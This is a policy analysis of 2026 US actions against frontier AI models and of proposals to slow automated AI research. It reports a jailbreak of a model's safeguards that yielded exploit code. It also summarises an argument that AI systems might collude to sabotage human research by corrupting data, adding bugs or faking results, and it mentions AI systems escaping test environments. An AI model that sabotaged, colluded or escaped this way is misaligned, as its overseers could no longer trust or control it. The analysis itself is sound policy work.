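The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's files. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers.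 A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. A short order does less damage than a long one, but it may end before a court can rule on it.

### The alleged danger

Commerce acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused.

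Anthropic gave a very different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It also said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

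If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't deny attackers any help that Amazon had shown it could give, because they could get the same help elsewhere. But the finding might still have been a warning, since a gap that lets harmless requests through might also let dangerous ones through. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, so people can get past the outer safeguards without reaching the dangerous abilities. It also accepts that someone will probably find a much broader bypass eventually.

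The model used earlier shows how reasonable officials could disagree about such a finding. Suppose they start by putting the chance that Fable 5's safeguards have a serious gap at 10 percent, and Amazon's result is twice as likely if such a gap exists. The result raises their estimate to 18 percent. If there is an even chance that proof would come too late, a measure that costs 5 requires an estimate of 15 percent, so it is justified. A measure that costs 10 requires 29 percent, so they should wait. A weak warning could therefore have justified a quick fix or closer monitoring without justifying a worldwide withdrawal.

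The alleged bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users were trusted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new.

Outsiders can't tell for certain whether this was a false alarm. The most useful evidence comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were that good, the case for the order was weak. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Gizmodo reported in June, citing The Wall Street Journal, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews for the time being.

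The end of the order doesn't settle the question either, because Commerce would have restored access whether it had recognised a mistake or Anthropic had fixed a real problem. On the public evidence, the alarm about Amazon's particular technique looks false, but there is much less evidence about whether Fable 5 had a more serious gap.

### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", all of whom lost access on a Friday evening without warning. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost only the advantage of the best model over the next best. The partners using Mythos 5 for defence may have lost more. For two weeks they couldn't use it to look for vulnerabilities, even though the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks.

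More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. This quick reversal was possible because both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled.

Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government tests and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.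 Another company could not learn from this statement what it would have to do to get its own model back.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off the company's models at will could have hindered those plans. A company in that position has a strong reason to agree to requests it considers mistaken.

### How a voluntary framework became de facto licensing

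Two weeks after the withdrawal, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI announced that it was releasing them only to a small group of trusted partners "at their request". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case. It reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. RANE thinks the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

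Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government asks a company to hold back a model, and the company knows what happened to Anthropic after it refused. When officials later approve the model, their approval is much like a licence, even though no law requires one.

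People with very different politics agree on this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the process was more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's.

The administration finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and which are the hardest to recall. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even the companies that officials briefed rely largely on memory. Companies outside the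 meetings know even less, and critics cited by Nolan (2026) fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies over this secrecy. The group argues that officials have shared "almost no details" about how the framework works, who takes part, how they select companies or what legal authority they have for the reviews.

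### The request to pause cryptography research

In December, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had also asked AI companies to pause some of their research. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The private discussions had been going on since the summer, and it is unclear whether every company paused. On 8 December, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause.

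In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but announced no pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

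Whether a pause would help depends on how close rivals are to finding the same weaknesses. If they are far behind and likely to steal the work, pausing it leaves them less to steal. If they are about to find the weaknesses anyway, a pause mostly delays defenders. The companies have seen their own results, and the NSA may know more about foreign research, so each side has evidence the other lacks.

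The government also urged everyone to move quickly to the newer standards, which is easier to defend. The change is useful even if nobody exploits these weaknesses, because future quantum computers may threaten the older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Outsiders have even less to go on in the cryptography case than in the Fable case, because the companies and the government agreed to keep the details secret. In June Anthropic had a reason to dispute the government's evidence in public, and much of what people know about the order comes from that dispute. On 2 December the NSA called the cryptography discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic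 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit for now.

### Secrecy, speed and discretion

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Attackers could use a working bypass published before the company has fixed it. Publishing a weakness in encryption is worse, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Companies could also train their models to do well on published tests. Officials who had to consult the public before each order couldn't act within days, and a written rule may not fit the next danger. VandeHei, who thinks the NSA has slowed more unreleased models than the public knows, calls the agency's handling of the cryptography findings "smart, proactive thinking". Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic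 may have been legitimate.

These are stronger reasons for keeping technical evidence secret, often only for a while, than for hiding the criteria. Tech Policy Press suggests officials could keep their test questions classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether the rules cover them. Without seeing the criteria, companies can't prepare to meet them, and courts and legislatures can't check whether officials applied them correctly.

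The lack of published criteria also makes it hard to tell caution from favouritism. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When Commerce sent its letter, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence that officials weren't simply singling out Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products that people were already using. Officials haven't published any reasons for this difference, though they may have had good ones.

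Conner also imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Nobody has reported this happening, but under secret rules, outsiders might not find out if it did.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It has proposed scoring each bypass on how much new ability it gives attackers, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on new ability. The company drafted this scale after losing access to its own product, so someone else should probably assign the scores and decide what score triggers an order. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial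 review and possibly a congressional override.

Better criteria for hacking ability still wouldn't cover automated AI research. The executive order's classified tests measure only cyber abilities, and the think tank IAPS has asked officials to consider both the acceleration of AI research and models that companies never intend to release. The June order would have been a poor way to stop such research because it took the models away from customers and foreign employees but didn't bar Anthropic's American researchers from using them to build the next ones.

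## The argument for holding back until more is known

Two weeks after the June order, Dean Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, that nobody, apparently including the government, knew what an AI company had to do to get a new model approved. Ball was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to his *Biography*. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, but he thinks governments don't yet know enough to write good rules for automated AI research and that bad rules would be hard to undo.

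### Ball's case against standards

Ball made this case in February 2026, in two essays for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In the first, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he assumes that companies will soon automate much of their research and asks how much difference it will make. He estimates that better methods now raise efficiency by about 400 percent a year. Automated researchers might raise this to 480 or 800 percent. If a great deal of easy progress is left, they might raise it to 4,000 percent, but he considers this unlikely.

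Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says that even in the cautious forecast, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the other extreme, superintelligence arrives within a couple of years of serious automation. The essay treats both as possible and says that policymakers most need to understand the uncertainty itself.

Ball grants that the public relies on faith in the companies. When he wrote, the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models, no testing requirements for AI systems built by other AI systems, and no specific limits on what companies could do with the results. He still called this "the best option on the table". He doubts that officials could design effective standards, and thinks trying would probably make the companies' practices less safe. He adds that advanced AI will change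 what standards can achieve and what people want from them.

Ball explained the worry about bad rules in a September 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said nobody knew how future models would learn new skills on the job. They might keep a very long record of their work in view, which would call for rules much like those for today's models. Or they might change their own internal parameters as they worked, so that a model that passed a test in January could be a different model by February. A legislature that guesses wrong may be stuck with the rules it wrote. Ball makes an exception for problems where experts know both the danger and the remedy, such as the threat quantum computers pose to encryption.

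Others have also found the design problem hard. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell examine whether governments could approve frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and conclude that a simple version of that system would fit the risks badly. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what a ban on self-improvement would prohibit. Such a ban might or might not cover a programming agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

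Ball's argument assumes that late action can work better than early action, whereas the earlier model assumed it could not. Suppose a rule written today would prevent 20 percent of the loss, a rule written after proof would prevent 60 percent, and the first would block the second. If the chance of danger is 36 percent and either rule costs 5, the government should act now only if the chance that waiting for proof would leave it too late to act is above 89 percent, compared with 16 percent in the original example.

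The result depends on the early rule being permanent. If the government can replace it with the better one once proof arrives, paying for both, the 89 percent falls to 69 percent. If the early rule also costs only 1, the figure falls to 14 percent. Ball's argument is therefore strong against expensive rules that are hard to replace, but much weaker against cheap ones that expire. California's experience gives him some support. He argued against defining dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, but the bill that became law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations from the earlier bill that failed.

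Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules, however. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argue that if the danger becomes obvious, public pressure may produce ill-considered or draconian laws. They cite a proposed ban on AI data centres. Ball's own account of the June order fits this pattern. He recalls that some officials and their allies had spent a year playing down catastrophic risks, which a leaked draft order called a "purely speculative suspicion". When the government acted, it had no standard to apply.

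MacCarthy and Beier (2026) object in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the harm has already begun. In the summer of 2026, badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, before the public had access to the models involved. They also cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of failed experiments. They want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. This partly meets Ball's objection, since officials wouldn't have to invent the technical rules themselves. Officials would also have a narrower problem to solve than the whole of self-improvement.

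### Private auditors instead of standards

Ball concedes that most of the public and most policymakers may not notice when AI progress accelerates, especially at first. A government that waits for more evidence therefore needs someone inside the companies to collect it. Ball proposes independent, expert auditors who would check whether AI companies do what they say they do.

Ball's model is financial auditing. A law that made Walmart publish its accounts would achieve little if nobody could check them. In the United States, private firms do the checking, a private body writes the accounting standards, and a federal agency oversees that body. He estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1 percent of a listed company's revenue, or under $10 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

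AI companies publish safety policies, but no auditor checks whether they follow them. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the advocacy group The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken California's new law by not following its own safety policy. Ball takes no position on the allegation but complains that people had to argue about it on social media because no trusted body could settle it.

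In February he expected independent checks to become practical within a year or two. They could begin without a law, for example if insurers required them. By June he had a fuller plan, in which a federal agency would license the auditors, some of whom might specialise in how companies manage self-improvement. The government could make certification compulsory, or reward it with protection from some lawsuits or access to government contracts.

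Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay more than the government, buy computing power quickly and use AI to check companies continuously. Foreign governments might also trust them more than an American agency. The recent history of CAISI, the government's testing unit, helps his case. He says officials hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. OpenAI, which Ball said in June he would join, wants a stronger CAISI to measure AI self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

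The auditors would examine the whole company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball later added that companies make many models, may soon change them daily or hourly, and need ever less computing power to reach a given ability. This approach suits automated research because testing a single model cannot show whether a self-improvement loop is closed.

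Ball admits that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, that the industry might capture the auditors, and that the cost could keep new companies out. He also accepts that auditors would at first only check a company against its own rules. That might achieve little under Anthropic's July policy, which counts its threshold for automated research as met if Anthropic determines that it is. An auditor could confirm that the company had followed the policy without learning whether the danger was real. Ball replies that the companies are currently best placed to write good rules, and that auditors would learn enough inside them to help write better ones.

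The penalties may also be weakest where the danger is greatest. A company that lost its certificate would also lose customers, insurance and government contracts, but those losses would matter less to a company that keeps its best model for its own research. The auditors would also need a right to see the records. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was close to what Ball has in mind, the company could refuse requests for data and redact the results.

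### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has a different reason to doubt that self-improvement is imminent. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would threaten people, and applies it to the AI's own position. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave. He makes three claims:

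1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason not to, because the improved system might pursue different goals and destroy or replace the original.
2. Most such systems would be able to recognise this danger before they could improve themselves.
3. They could cooperate to prevent improvement, even if competition pushed each of them towards it.

Training often produces a goal slightly different from the intended one, and the first claim depends on this. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which needed keys. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

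An AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting clips is quicker and come to value casting. The two systems would then compete for metal, and the successor would be more capable. The first AI couldn't easily copy its goal into the successor, because it would have to find that goal among billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. Making exact copies of itself wouldn't solve the problem either if each copy valued only the metal it bent itself.

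For the second claim, Salib considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk comes first | Holds off until it can align a successor | Low |
| Self-improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops | Moderate |
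| Alignment comes first, or second after self-improvement | Improves as far as it can without stopping | High |

Salib expects AI to gain the easiest ability first. Most people can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AI is likely to gain these abilities in a dangerous order only if alignment is easy, in which case people would probably solve it soon too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

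The third claim relies on AI systems being able to cooperate in ways people cannot, such as by showing each other their code. The systems might also hinder human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results.

Salib's argument covers decisions that an AI makes for itself, but people direct AI research today. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and improve later versions. The model could do this work without having a goal of creating a successor. Salib excludes tools of this kind from his argument, and he warns that people could waste the pause he predicts by pushing AI beyond human ability themselves. A company could also start a closed loop of AI improvement. The AI could then prevent improvement only by refusing or sabotaging the work.

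The second claim also skips a step, because a system that can describe a danger won't necessarily act to avoid it. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. Later models have nevertheless helped to build their successors. This doesn't refute the predicted plateau, which concerns AI that matches people at all mental work, but it weakens one reason for expecting it.

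Even if the third claim is true, it offers little comfort, because AI systems that secretly ruined their developers' experiments would already be out of control. Salib's argument is a reason to worry less about an AI that starts improving itself unprompted, but it has little bearing on a company that automates its research on purpose. Salib doesn't use it to oppose regulation, and he wants regulators to concentrate on cyberattacks, deception and weapons.

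### Doubts about the evidence

Some critics think there is little sign of a self-improvement loop to regulate. In June 2026 Anthropic cited the share of its code that AI writes as one sign that self-improvement might be near. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said the share of code shows that AI is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

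They are right about the code, since even an eightfold increase may speed up model improvement only slightly. Other evidence that summer supported the same view. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own data suggested a new, faster trend for its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled, but its finding relied on benchmarks rather than counts of code and included models that the public couldn't use.

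Salvaggio explains why rising benchmark scores might mislead. Companies train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so models improve most at tasks of that kind, including programming. Those gains don't show that models are improving at the other things research requires.

This is also why he finds the "self" in self-improvement unclear. Each automated step replaces a person's judgment with some signal, such as whether a program passes its tests. There are good signals for code, but not for deciding which question to ask or when to abandon an approach. Without good signals for those decisions, he expects a closed loop to amplify its own output. Many copies of the same model would repeat the same ideas because they share the same training.

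He cites a study that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they chose poor hypotheses, made little use of feedback and didn't start again when an approach had clearly failed.

This is good evidence that the loop isn't closed, but weaker evidence against a dangerous acceleration, because people can still supply the judgment. Ball describes a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors to test her ideas. The pace at Anthropic seems to have doubled under roughly those conditions, with people still choosing the direction.

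### The commercial motive

The companies also have something to gain, because a company that seems close to automating its own research may look more valuable to investors. On 4 June, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and METR published its assessment two weeks before trading was due to begin.

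A company's claim about itself deserves less weight if the company would be likely to make it even if it were false. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Anthropic would say self-improvement was near if it were, and a 60 percent chance if it weren't. Anthropic's statement should then raise a 10 percent estimate that self-improvement is near only to 14 percent. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) lists several signs of automation, such as OpenAI's report that the amount of work its AI agents did per researcher, measured in working days, rose elevenfold in five months. Most of the figures come from the companies, and METR's is the exception.

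Questioning METR's motives is a weaker objection to its finding. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry. Anthropic did choose what METR could see, but METR took no payment and published estimates that undercut its own headline.

Anthropic also has reasons not to exaggerate. A company that calls its product dangerous invites restrictions, and Anthropic had already lost access to two models in June. In August, its public risk report described the company's acceleration less dramatically than the private version did. People who argue against regulation have interests too. Ball has disclosed a small stake in a company that insures AI risks, and he advises METR, which might become one of the auditors he proposes.

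### What acting too early could cost

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the harms of premature rules are easy to overlook because they are diffuse and delayed. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

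The first risk is that bad rules will last and favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. A legislature can reduce this risk by giving rules an expiry date and exempting smaller developers, as California largely did. But an expiry date helps only if legislators are willing to let the rules lapse.

Restrictions can also delay benefits such as new medicines. Ball points out that companies earn back much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that they learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use it. These losses come mainly from blocking releases. A limit on automated research inside a company would leave its existing products on sale, although it would delay better ones. Fist and Khan argue that the company could move staff and chips to applying AI in other fields or to making it safer. If it did, society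 might lose less than the word "slowdown" suggests.

Ball worries most about concentrated power. He thinks AI is much more likely to turn out badly if only a few groups, including the government, can use the best models. Restrictions on release could cause this, but so could unrestricted research, because companies already use new models for weeks or months before the public gets them. If research speeds up tenfold, a company's two-month lead over the public will equal 20 months of progress at the old pace.

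The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that anyone who wants a slowdown should bar the leading company from using its best model for frontier research while giving everyone else access. This would reduce the leader's advantage, but the frontier might still advance, contrary to Howard's claim, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Howard opposes a slowdown and would rather spread the technology as widely as possible.

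Advocates of holding back have no complete answer to the fear that rivals will catch up. A country that slows down alone for six months loses up to six months of its lead. It loses less if its rivals depend on copying its models, because they slow down too. Giansiracusa thinks there is "zero chance" of a slowdown even among American companies. If he is right, asking one company to stop would achieve little, though requiring all of them to keep records would still be possible.

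Acting early on a danger that doesn't appear also damages credibility. Ball expects commentators to dismiss the warnings as hype even if research does accelerate, because the change may be hard to see from outside. Temporary measures that impose little burden risk less credibility. Waiting can damage credibility too, as it did for the officials who had dismissed the danger before June.

### Different triggers for different policies

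Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can introduce different measures at different times. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Economic measures, such as more generous unemployment insurance, can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages. Governments should fund research and technical expertise in any case.

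The earlier formula shows why this makes sense. The table uses made-up costs and chances, and assumes that each measure would prevent 60 percent of a loss of 100.

| Measure | Cost | Chance of being too late after waiting for proof | Act now if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better protection against theft of models | 1 | 50% | 3% |
| Large programme for displaced workers | 20 | 10% | 83% |
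| Halt to automated AI research | 20 | 50% | 50% |

A halt to research is hard to place in this scheme because it is a security measure with a large economic cost. Demonstrated capability might justify better security and independent audits long before it justifies a halt. Delaying economic measures may also be riskier than it looks. Sarma and colleagues warn that jobs could disappear too suddenly for the usual remedies, and that setting up insurance and retraining takes years. Governments would have to build these systems early even if they did not use them until later.

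Sarma and colleagues also advise against automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer indicators that make officials reconsider their assumptions, such as AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's estimate, AI leads 26 percent of the company's research and development work and collaborates on 90 percent, so officials could conclude from the same data that AI is well below that level or far above it.

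People who want to wait still need to say what evidence would change their minds. Ball changed his view of frontier regulation soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and he later supported California's disclosure law. But in his 2026 essays he doesn't name a result that would lead him to support restricting automated research. Without a named result, his auditors could report steady acceleration for a year while officials kept debating whether they knew enough.

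## Proposals to slow or limit automated AI research

People who want to slow down automated AI research disagree about how much evidence they need before starting. AI companies and their employees have mostly asked governments to build the means of slowing down now and decide later whether to use them. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries proposed that states should meet when AI crosses a capability threshold. The UN's human rights chief and several campaigners want immediate limits on self-improvement. Incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI systems got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, made many of these calls more urgent.

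### Building the means to slow down

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that safety research and social institutions could keep up. The company expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

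Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a coordinated one. It would change which company was in front, but it wouldn't start the wider public deliberation that Anthropic considers missing. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left these questions open, and promised to research verification and talk with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

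It doesn't take much evidence to justify building such an option. Suppose, as in the last section's table, that halting automated research causes a loss of 20 and that there is an even chance that proof of danger will arrive in time. A halt by all the leading developers prevents 60 of a loss of 100, but a halt by only one prevents 10, which is less than the loss it causes, so halting alone isn't worthwhile even with proof. When the danger is real, being able to halt together is therefore worth half of 60 − 20, or 20. If building that ability takes 1, it is worth doing when the chance of danger is above 5 percent.

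In June, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI, urges industry pause*. This is compatible with Anthropic's position, since Anthropic also wanted governments involved, but OpenAI didn't say it would slow down if others did.

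On 28 July, employees of both companies and many others published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

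SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) that the statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build frontier models. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

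The signatories know the technology well, and many have a financial interest in building it quickly, which makes their worry more credible. But the statement commits them to very little, and a company could support it without changing what it does. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it. They don't say which tools for slowing development they mean, how much slowing would be enough, or what evidence would lead them to use the tools.

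OpenAI supported the proposal in a company statement, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It offered to help with work led by the US government. Mowshowitz argues for starting early because, without preparation, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse mechanisms. The June order against Anthropic's models is an example of what he fears, because officials in a hurry used an export rule not designed for AI models.

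In September, Amodei went from wanting the option to slow AI development to wanting to slow it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies should keep developing AI but take the time to build adequate safeguards. He called for outside evaluation, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) describes the proposal as a coordinated slowdown, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported.

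The state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws had asked the companies for something similar earlier that month. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. Agreement among rival chief executives is unusual and probably makes a deal easier. However, they can all sincerely support a slowdown and still disagree about who should slow down first and by how much.

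### Meeting when a threshold is crossed

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. The group included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. They asked companies to accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

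The leaders didn't say which thresholds they meant or who would declare that an AI system had crossed one. The company developing a system has the best evidence but also the most to lose. In July 2026 several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached the "critical" level in its own policy, at which it had promised to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reported that OpenAI didn't confirm this. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, based on forecasts that outsiders couldn't check.

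A government could make the declaration instead, but other governments might suspect it of trying to hold back their companies. An international body would be more neutral, but it would need inspectors who could read company records and a rule for when the inspectors disagree. The most alarmed government would decide if any one member could call a meeting, and the least alarmed would decide if every member had to agree.

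The evidence may well be ambiguous. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On that evidence, a body that could meet only after proving a doubling couldn't meet, while one required to meet unless it could rule out a doubling would have to. The second rule seems better for deciding whether to meet, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. But if the meeting automatically led to something further, such as a halt, a false alarm would do more harm.

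States may have little time to negotiate. METR's assessment took eleven weeks of work at one company. In the central calculation based on the September 2026 paper, the pace of software progress rises from twofold to tenfold in about seven and a half months. If a body spent eleven weeks confirming the doubling, states would have about five months left to negotiate measures and put them into effect. They could save time by agreeing beforehand on what each state would do, but the leaders didn't propose this.

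Neither the United States nor China signed at launch, and most frontier AI companies are based there, so other states can't order those companies to stop. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that diplomacy between the two was getting harder, even though the G7 and all 193 UN members had both held talks on AI within about six weeks.

The signatories have some leverage. Every leading chip factory depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the European Union can refuse access to its large market. But withholding chip-making machines would mostly affect the supply of chips years from now, and software progress could accelerate on chips that companies already own. Losing European customers would also matter little to a company that keeps its best model for its own research. The signatories could still agree on common tests and procedures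 without the United States or China, which might join later. Stopping an intelligence explosion would probably require their participation.

### Limiting self-improvement now

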